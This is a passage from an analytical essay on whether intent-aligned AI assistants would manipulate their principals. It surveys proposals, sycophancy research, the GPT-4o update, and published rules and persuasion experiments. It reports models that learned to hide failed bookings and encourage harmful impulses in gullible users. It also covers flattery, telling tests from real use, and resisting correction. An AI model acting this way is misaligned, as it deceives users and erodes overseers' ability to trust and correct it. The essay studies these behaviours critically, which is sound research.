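The result changes if there is one powerful experience that moves her a full point towards cats, and nothing comparable for dogs. The commenter suggested that a natural choice would be to give equal weight to the futures in which she eventually has this experience and those in which she never does. Her average view then moves by half a point. Other weights give other answers:

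| Weight on futures with the experience | Average shift towards cats | Shift by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | Tie |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 |

The commenter considered giving less weight to complicated and strange courses of action. That would reduce the shift if the experience was hard to arrange, but increase it if shielding her from the experience was harder. Equal weights don't solve the problem either, because the result depends on how the assistant divides up its options. If it counts ten versions of the experience as ten separate actions and withholding it as one, equal weights put Ruth ten-elevenths of a point towards cats.

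So whoever chooses the weights largely decides how much Ruth's assistant will favour cats. Ruth could choose them herself, but she probably has no opinion about how likely a strange experience with a cat ought to be. The paperclip advertisement is an easier case because nearly any sensible choice of weights leads to rejecting it.

### When the unusual self is right

A future self may be unusual because something went well. ARC gives the example of the air people breathe. If slightly changing its composition or pressure made people go mad, too gradually for an observer to notice, most of the atmospheres an AI could imagine would produce a mad Ruth, and the sane Ruth would be outvoted. ARC's remedy is to start from the average but let other considerations override it, such as which conditions most resemble those that people are adapted to. Unlike Harms's formula, it deliberately doesn't use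 what would happen if the AI did nothing, because someone else might be manipulating Ruth in that case.

Dai asked ARC why the test wouldn't also filter out good arguments, such as one a friend might make to Ruth. Christiano replied that, if all went well, it would filter out anything that significantly changed her values unless she specifically wanted it. She can choose which arguments to hear, just as she can want food without wanting to eat random collections of atoms. But if she can't say whether her friend is helping or manipulating her, the method won't teach her AI the difference, and Christiano wrote that "you're on your own". He mentioned that people could reflect separately until they were wise enough to judge one another, talk only to people they trusted, or commit early to avoiding powerful AI advisers.

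Dai had thought the appendix was proposing something more ambitious, and suggested that ARC make this limit clear. The limit is serious for an assistant because people often want advice without knowing in advance what kind will change their minds. The billionaire who wanted to learn what makes a charity good was in this position. The test would protect him from a freak advertisement for one charity, but he would still have to decide which kinds of teaching to allow.

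### Changes of mind a person would trust

Demski proposes examining how someone changed their mind, whereas ARC proposes comparing the results. His *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) starts with endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs about something if she expects that she would adopt them once she learned what they were. A chess novice endorses a grandmaster's moves in this way. She can't predict the next move, but she would copy it if she were playing the same game.

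The philosopher Bas van Fraassen applied the idea to a person's own future opinions. His reflection principle says that

P_now(A | P_later(A) = p) = p

If Ruth learns that she will later give a claim A the probability *p*, she should give it that probability now. For example, if she learns that she will look up a mushroom tomorrow and then be 80% sure it is poisonous, she should be 80% sure today.

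There are well-known exceptions. In a year Ruth will have forgotten what she ate yesterday, so she shouldn't defer to her later self about it, and she shouldn't defer to her drunk self about whether she can drive. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) takes van Fraassen's principle to cover learning and other favourable changes, and adds a separate principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones. According to Beardman's *A non-factualist defense of the reflection principle*, philosophers generally agree that the principle doesn't give your future self authority over you if your thinking is less than ideal. So anyone applying the principle first has to sort good changes from bad ones.

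Demski calls a change of mind legitimate if it deserves this kind of trust. Many people expect they would enjoy heroin and want more of it, but avoid it because they don't regard that change as legitimate. He thinks they would avoid a manipulative AI for the same reason.

Demski applies this to the feedback that people will give an AI later. An AI that trusts all its future feedback will shut down on Tuesday if it predicts that people will say on Wednesday that it should have. But it may also manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, since it trusts that approval as much as any other. He would train the AI to trust only legitimate feedback. Ruth's later love of paperclips would then give her assistant no reason to show her the advertisement, because the assistant would not treat her approval as evidence that showing it was right.

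This removes the incentive to manipulate as long as the AI knows which feedback is legitimate. Demski doesn't expect legitimacy to have a simple definition. He lists dozens of things that can make reasoning more trustworthy, including that nobody steered it towards a chosen conclusion and that it survives attempts to disprove it. He says an AI that ruled out many ways of manipulating people but missed some could easily be catastrophic. He also warns against searching for whatever people would endorse most, since that search would probably find a case where their judgement fails. He hopes that people and AIs can improve the AI's notion of legitimacy together, in a basin of attraction like Christiano's. A commenter objected that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict and that applying different ones could lead to different results, so this process may not converge on a single outcome.

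### What the principal would conclude with unlimited time

A third standard compares the principal with an ideal version of herself. In *Whose expected value?*, Jesse Clifton (2025) states it as a standard for beliefs, which should match what we expect an ideal version of ourselves to believe. Byrnes's baseline of unlimited reflection, from Max's case, applies it to manipulation. The standard works better for beliefs, because we have reason to defer to an ideal self that is more likely to be right about the facts. It is less clear why Ruth should defer to an ideal self about whether to love cats.

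Byrnes had doubts of his own. Someone with literally unlimited time might go mad, and reflection might not lead everyone to true beliefs. The three standards can also disagree:

| Influence on Ruth | Possible future selves | Legitimate deliberation | Ideal reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paperclip advertisement | Reject it | Rejects it | Rejects it, unless she would have come to love paperclips anyway |
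| A sound argument that she would rarely hear | Reject it, unless she wanted such arguments | Accepts it | Accepts it if she would agree on reflection |
| Secret pressure towards a view she would reach anyway | Accept it, unless they mind the secrecy | Rejects it | Accepts it |

The criterion of legitimate deliberation comes closest to the ordinary meaning of manipulation, because it depends on how the principal is influenced. It also relies most on the assistant already knowing which means of influence are acceptable.

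### Whose wants is the assistant serving?

Judging an influence by future selves requires someone to decide which of them count. The commenter who summarised ARC's test would let Ruth ignore selves with crazy beliefs, or selves that had been through something plainly unacceptable. That works for excluding a Ruth who has been drugged. But if a popular movement has persuaded half the possible Ruths, excluding them assumes that the movement manipulated them, and including them assumes that it didn't. Another commenter accepted this circularity, writing that a person's values should determine which possible futures help define those values.

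In ARC's procedure, Ruth chooses one step at a time, but mostly through the assistant's predictions of what she would say. ARC regards the risk of small errors adding up as inevitable, since people already make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow. The commenter was less confident about using only future humans as judges, and guessed that this would give "garbage outcomes" with extremely intelligent AIs. The commenter thought the method might still work in practice if Ruth could hand the judging to an aligned AI before AIs became that intelligent. Ruth would then need an AI she could trust not to manipulate her, which the test was supposed to help provide.

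Such an assistant may also no longer be following Ruth's wants. Byrnes wondered whether an AI that aimed at the results of ideal reflection would resist correction now, and whether it was really an attempt to learn human values. The same worry applies to ARC's test if Ruth tells her assistant to stop and it predicts that nearly all her future selves would want it to continue. ARC answers part of this by saying that the AI needn't know in detail what those selves will want, because it can keep Ruth safe, gather resources for her and wait for her to decide. But it still has to choose between her present order and their predicted approval when the two conflict.

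An intent-aligned assistant could avoid that conflict by using the test only as a veto. It would act only when Ruth wants it to and her possible future selves don't object, and stop whenever she says so. If Ruth asked for this arrangement, the veto would be something she wants, like Owen's instruction. It would then also help the assistant meet premise 3, because the assistant could refuse to show her the advertisement without having to recognise it as manipulation.

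## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Most of the assistants discussed so far are imaginary, so whoever invents them can stipulate what they are trying to do. But developers train a real chatbot partly on people's judgements of its replies, and then have to infer what it is trying to do from its behaviour. Some of these chatbots flatter their users, and a few experimental ones have learned to deceive them.

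### How training on ratings works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it to imitate good answers to sample requests, which they call supervised fine-tuning. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and developers fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each reply a score *r* so as to predict those choices. In the usual version,

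probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

This process can turn a small bias among the raters into a large one in the chatbot, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show. (Sycophancy is the usual name for a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree.) In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each reply like this, where β measures how hard the training pushes:

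new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and before training the chatbot is equally likely to agree or to correct the user. If 60% of raters prefer the reply that agrees, it scores about 0.41 higher than the correction. The effect of training depends on β, the weight it gives to the score. The trained chatbot agrees 60% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 5 and 98% if β is 10. If 60% of raters had preferred the correction, training with a β of 10 would have reduced agreement to about 2%.

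Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

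A good rating is evidence that a user got what they wanted, but it can be misleading. The user may not know that the reply is false, may rate the advice before its consequences are clear, or may enjoy being told they are right. Users also rate a reply after it has affected them, so someone who has been talked into something rates the conversation from their new point of view. Byrnes's warning about AIs that maximise people's ratings therefore applies here.

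### Learning which users to deceive

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
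|---|---|---|
| A user in therapy feels tempted by drugs, violence or theft | Supporting the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where he can't see it | Not mentioning an error | To say the booking had worked, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk him out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | His enjoyment, if he goes ahead | To leave out the risks so that he would |
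| A user asks a political question that reveals his opinion | Agreeing with him | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Versions of another model, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues also trained a model with simulated therapy users of whom only 2% were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background descriptions that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful impulses and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result didn't depend on those particular hints.

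Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage the user from travelling instead. In one reply, it asked the user whether he was sure he wanted to go to New York in that weather.

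Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. A model that harms only 2% of its users would produce about 20 harmful conversations in a random 1,000, but it might produce none in a test made up of ordinary questions. The added safety training improved some scores without making the therapy model much safer.

The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the ratings so that harmful behaviour would score well. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often real training produces such behaviour. But it shows that a model can learn to manipulate people selectively, without anyone intending it, because doing so earns better ratings.

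*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a milder case with real users, in which a chatbot was trained to earn "love" reactions. People often leave these reactions as they end a conversation. The share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, and it sometimes said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. The reactions did show satisfaction, but the chatbot learned to imitate the circumstances in which people gave them.

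### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company explained what went wrong with the update in two statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May).

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

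The new model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

OpenAI's standard tests had given mostly good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Users' approval had therefore shaped both the model's training and the decision to release it.

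The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the ratings looked good.

OpenAI also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with advice that people like at first but soon regret. But it wouldn't help someone like Bob, who was most satisfied in the long term if the AI turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

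### How much do chatbots flatter people?

The problem extended beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

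Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to do things like apologise. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. People still trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that people rated the flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality.

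In one of the experiments, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. This made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. But nobody told them that the reply would take their side whatever they had done, so the experiment didn't test the effect of disclosing that. Someone who asks whether he was wrong might well object to getting a reply that was bound to take his side, even if he had rated it highly.

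In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a chatbot into agreeing, and sent them to 14 models. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points when a description of the user came just before the message.

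This casts some doubt on premise 3. The models became worse at resisting their principal when they knew more about him, though one might expect that knowledge to make them better at telling what he would object to. Knowledge of the user can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier conversation with a *different* user also increased inappropriate agreement, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it.

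Newer models may flatter people less. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that overly discouraging or moralising replies, which it calls "wet blanket" responses, had become slightly more common. If a user wants an honest opinion of his business plan, a needlessly gloomy reply serves him no better than a flattering one.

### Does the flattery come from the ratings?

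Recent studies suggest that ratings explain only part of this flattery, which weakens the case that the chatbots have learned to seek approval.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often because the user was right. The collections differed most when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, raters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters in a collection designed to represent diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

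Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after training on preferences. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is compatible with what Shapira and colleagues found, because the average may hardly change if training increases agreement on some questions and reduces it on others.

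The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and leaned further if the suggestion came from a professor than from someone unreliable. That is partly sensible, since a professor's opinion is evidence. But when a user simply objected to an answer the model had already given, these models mostly kept it, while every version with further training gave up correct answers more often. If the user named another answer, most of the models with further training abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

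Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models without further training abandoned correct answers 59–78% of the time. They had pressed the models harder, with objections that escalated to claims of authority, arguments and citations.

A chatbot can therefore flatter people without seeking their approval. It may have learned to do this from text in which people are polite to each other, or from sample answers that developers gave it to imitate. Most of these studies measure only behaviour, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update makes a claim about motive when it describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

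### Were these systems ever intent-aligned?

On one reading, none of this affects the claim. A chatbot that tells a customer he has a ticket when he doesn't isn't trying to do what he wants. Williams and colleagues rewarded it for getting his approval, and that is what it learned to do. It doesn't satisfy premise 1, so the claim doesn't apply to it.

This reasoning is convincing for the booking assistant, because the customer plainly wants a ticket and would want to know if he didn't have one. But it would be a mistake to apply it to every chatbot. If manipulating someone were enough to prove that a chatbot had never been intent-aligned, no chatbot could be a counterexample. A model that praises a bad business plan might be seeking approval, repeating a habit, or trying to help someone it wrongly believes wants encouragement. In the last case it could be intent-aligned, and its mistake would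 be a failure of premise 3.

Developers can't write down what every user wants, so they rely heavily on people's judgements of whether a chatbot has provided it. If this produces assistants that seek approval instead, then nobody knows how to build one that tries to do what its principal wants. Nor would anyone know how to recognise one, because an assistant that seeks approval also behaves well whenever bad behaviour would lose it approval.

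The part about building is too strong as a general claim. Developers train on more than approval. OpenAI also rewards replies for being correct, safe and consistent with its published rules of conduct, and the GPT-4o trouble began when approval gained weight relative to its main training signal. Raters don't always favour flattery. Developers could also penalise agreement with false beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would keep training from making such agreement more common.

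Using such a penalty doesn't refute the claim, because the penalty may be part of what makes the assistant intent-aligned. But under the claim, developers weren't supposed to need a definition of manipulation, and a developer who uses the penalty still has to define unwarranted agreement well enough for a program to detect it. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach the chatbot to exploit the detector's errors. The booking assistant did something similar when the filter stopped it from lying.

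It is harder to say whether users can recognize an intent-aligned assistant. Less flattery is good for users whatever the reason for it, but it doesn't show what an assistant is trying to do. The claim that intent-aligned assistants refrain from manipulating their principals may be true and still be of little use to someone who can't tell whether he has one.

### Telling an aligned assistant from one that seeks approval

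A useful test has to separate what the user wants from what earns a good rating. The booking task does this, because the truth gets a bad rating and the user can't see the lie. Another test would compare two users who differ only in how easily others can lead them. Williams and colleagues made pairs like this to illustrate their results. A third would have someone other than the user rate the conversation, let the assistant know what the rater likes, and then change the rater's tastes. Here is what one would expect from three kinds of assistant:

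| Test | Tries to do what the user wants | Seeks approval | Agrees out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A booking fails where the user can't see it | Reports the failure | Hides it if he is unlikely to find out before rating | Probably reports it |
| One of two similar users is easily led | Gives both the same warnings | Warns only the user who will reward it | Treats both alike |
| The rater starts to reward insults that the user would hate | Doesn't insult him | Insults him | Keeps agreeing with him |

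The last test would miss an assistant that learned to flatter because flattery earned good ratings, but that no longer takes ratings into account. It would look like an assistant that flatters out of habit. In one respect it would be easier to correct, because it wouldn't look for new ways to win approval.

An assistant's response to correction also helps show whether it wants to help users or win their approval. If it learns that users hate being lied to about bookings, a wish to help gives it no reason to start talking them out of their holidays, but a wish for approval does, because a failed booking still threatens its rating.

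The model's own account of its motives is weaker evidence. When Williams and colleagues let their therapy model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive the user for his supposed benefit. The researchers suspected that the model was finding justifications for advice that training had rewarded and that it would have given anyway. If so, its reasoning is not good evidence that it had good intentions and terrible judgement. Christiano's proposal to ask the AI what it is trying to achieve would work badly on a model that had come to believe its own justifications.

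All of these tests become less reliable if an assistant can tell it is being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. An approval-seeking assistant might report every failed booking during a test but hide some from real customers. Testers would have to check its behaviour in real conversations, including those with the few users whose approval is easiest to win.

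Examining a model's internals might help. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in each of their models that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model more or less sycophantic. But they identified the pattern by comparing answers that agreed with a user's opinion to answers that didn't, so it may be the same whether a model agrees out of habit or to win approval. Better evidence would come from finding where a model represents the rating it expects and showing that changing this expectation doesn't change its advice.

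## Written rules against manipulation for deployed assistants

Developers can't yet reliably tell what a chatbot is trying to do, so they also write down how they want it to behave and train it to comply. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT. Both companies tell their models not to manipulate people.

If an intent-aligned assistant would refrain from manipulating its principal, it wouldn't need a rule against doing so. But a company that isn't sure its assistant is intent-aligned has good reason to forbid manipulation anyway, so the existence of such rules doesn't refute the claim. Whoever writes a rule like this has to decide what it forbids and whom it protects.

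### What the two companies forbid

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also includes a version of the disclosure test, under which something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

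By this standard, a photograph of a diseased lung would probably be acceptable if the user had asked for help quitting smoking. The reminder that the garden of Owen's late mother is going wild is harder to classify, because it is accurate and arguably relevant to selling her house, but relies on guilt. Anthropic leaves such cases to Claude's judgement, which it generally prefers to detailed rules.

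Anthropic's test depends on what Claude would be comfortable with, whereas the most careful of Martin's three assistants asked what Martin would say if he knew. The two tests can give different answers when an assistant is sure it is right. An assistant that believed faith would save Martin's life might be comfortable admitting its plan, even if he would be furious to hear it.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a rule against the assistant steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". OpenAI lists four ways of steering: psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. The rule does not define psychological manipulation.

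Selective emphasis is a broad term, since every answer emphasises something, so OpenAI gives the model examples. If a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the model should give the advantages of both, and OpenAI marks a reply that argues for adoption on ethical grounds as a violation. On contested moral questions, the model should by default describe the main positions without taking one. It may persuade people who ask for it. For example, it should try to change a user's mind if they write "Taxes are bad. Change my mind".

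OpenAI's disclosure test is part of a separate rule against lying. Unless someone explicitly instructs it to, the assistant must not lie or covertly pursue goals that materially affect its behaviour "without disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level". This is stricter than Anthropic's test in that somebody has to agree to the influence. OpenAI also wants the assistant to report side effects of its advice that the user might not expect, with the main points first and a fuller record on request. That would help Owen, though his assistant would still choose the main points.

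OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes about teenagers, false premises and other matters, along with some small edits, but mention no change to either rule.

### Whose consent?

The phrase "relevant authority level" matters because a deployed assistant often serves both a business and its users. The business builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions, which users usually can't see. OpenAI ranks these instructions above the user's but below its own fixed rules.

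Suppose Nadia wants to cancel her gym membership and has to do it through the gym's chatbot. The gym has told the chatbot to offer her a discount first, which neither company would object to. It has also told the chatbot to say that the discount ends tonight, which is false.

Anthropic lets businesses restrict and shape what Claude does for users but doesn't let them turn it against those users' basic interests. It gives false urgency as an example of manipulation that Claude should avoid whatever the business wants. So Claude should offer Nadia the discount and leave out the deadline.

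OpenAI's rule against lying is a default that a business can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company doesn't want users to know which model its chatbot runs on, and the chatbot should tell users who ask that it isn't sure. OpenAI says the model should comply with such requests "without trying to police the truth". By that reasoning, the gym's chatbot might repeat the false deadline unless a higher-priority rule prohibited it, such as the one against breaking the law.

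A business can also give the model's answers a political slant. If it tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the model should do so. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The agenda in this case belongs to the business, so the rule against the assistant having its own agenda doesn't clearly apply. The business has also consented to the influence, although the user is the person being influenced.

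OpenAI also promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Its usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception, and it can act against a business that breaks them. In ChatGPT itself, it doesn't want outside customisation to introduce biases that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. But some of these protections for users depend on OpenAI finding out what a business has done.

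The claim doesn't protect Nadia here, because it is only about principals. If the gym is the principal, the assistant can do exactly what the gym wants while manipulating her. If the gym and Nadia are both principals, the assistant has to weigh her wish not to be manipulated against their other wants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that assistants should respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society, which is a different aim from doing what one principal wants. So even if the claim is true, users who aren't the principal need a separate rule to protect them.

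### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In November 2026, the political scientists Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, in which they gave a chatbot the kind of secret instruction that a disclosure test should catch. They built the chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and had them use it as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

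For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot argued against whichever view of the policy the user held. The instruction allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation had already turned to a related topic such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the chatbot without the instruction. At the end, people in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

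The researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error (−1.6 to 3.7 points) that included zero. The open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the hidden argument had a small effect, and the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large.

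Much of the difference came from how little argument people in the hidden group received. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never came across the subject. When the chatbot raised it, sentences naming the policy totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers estimate that people who received the hidden argument changed their views about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation.

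An earlier trial on the same platform suggests that something other than secrecy made the hidden argument weak. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly told either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's opinions vary.

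| Influence | Compared with | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of brief hidden argument about basic income | No argument | 0.034 |
| One assigned discussion of social media with a hidden slant | A balanced discussion | 0.168 |
| One open argument about basic income | A chat about autumn | 0.36 |

A hidden slant had about five times as much effect when people had a whole conversation about the topic, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. The experiment on basic income therefore shows that it is hard to slip a subject into conversations about other things, but it is less reassuring about a hidden slant in answers to questions people actually ask.

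The timing of the comparison also favours the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards and didn't run the follow-up survey they had planned for four weeks later, so they don't know how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

### How persuasive an open conversation can be

Other experiments have found large effects from open argument too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade 6,923 others. The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the political issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

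People who talked to the debaters moved 8.3 percentage points further towards the position argued than people who talked about something nonpolitical. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to a charity.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI had averaged 294 words and answered almost instantly. These results suggest that the AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it could supply and how fast.

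An assistant could use that kind of advantage openly. It could tell a user, "I'm going to give you a lot of facts quickly, because that tends to change people's minds", and then do it.

### What a disclosure test would allow

The hidden campaign about basic income fails a disclosure test, because most people would object if their assistant told them it had been arguing against their opinions for weeks while trying not to arouse suspicion. Even without being told, users of the version that ran the campaign were slightly more likely than other users to think their chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

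A rule based only on disclosure might allow the open conversation, because people could easily see what the chatbot was doing. They rated it much more likely to be trying to persuade them than the chatbot that talked about autumn, but they still changed their minds. The rule would clearly allow the conversation if the user had asked for the argument, as in OpenAI's example about taxes. It could therefore forbid the influence that moved opinion by 1 point and allow the influence that moved it by 21 points.

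This isn't necessarily a fault, because how much someone changes their mind doesn't measure how badly anyone has treated them. A good teacher changes people far more than a misleading advertisement does, but isn't more manipulative. In an open argument, people know that someone is trying to convince them, so they can check the claims, answer back or leave. Most people accept this kind of influence from friends, newspapers and politicians, and an assistant that refused to argue with a user who wanted an argument would serve that user badly.

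Open persuasion is also limited by people's willingness to take part. On the figures from Velez and colleagues, the open conversation would change overall opinion more than the hidden campaign only if at least 5% to 10% of users had one, depending on the measure. In September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. OpenAI's default of neutrality limits open persuasion further, since the model isn't meant to start arguing for a side on its own.

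A disclosure test protects people from hidden influence, but open influence can still lead them to false conclusions. The open chatbot in the basic-income experiment moved supporters against the policy and opponents towards it. At most one of those groups can have moved towards the right answer, if there is one. Dai's hypothetical adviser, who is honest but has a biased grasp of moral philosophy, is another example of the problem.

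People may also agree to an argument without realising how one-sided it will be. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after the AI argued for it, compared with 24–34% after various groups of humans did. A user who writes "change my mind" may expect something more like an argument with a friend. An assistant could tell him how often such conversations change people's minds and let him decide whether to go ahead. It could also offer to argue at a human pace, which would give him time to think but less information.

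### Does disclosure help people resist?

Telling people about an influence can weaken it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some of them used an interface that identified the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without the interface.

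That is strong evidence that the chatbot's influence depended on people not recognising it. It differs slightly from the disclosure test, because the interface also explained how each tactic might affect the user and what harm the hidden aim could do. People who got such warnings about honest advice might discount that advice too. Smith and colleagues caution that badly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical of AI in general.

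They also cite earlier research in which disclosure alone failed or backfired. Some people gave biased advice too much weight after learning of the bias, felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, or recognised the manipulation and did nothing about it. An assistant that discloses its aim may therefore still influence its principal in unwanted ways. OpenAI's consent requirement helps here, at least when the consent is the user's, because the assistant then has to stop if he says no.

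### Can a model apply the test to itself?

Herd's instruction not to manipulate the principal, by the principal's own standards, relied on language models already understanding manipulation well enough. They do know a good deal about it, in the sense that they can produce it without being told how. Smith and colleagues point to studies in which models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. Other models with hidden aims pushed people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, again without instructions about method.

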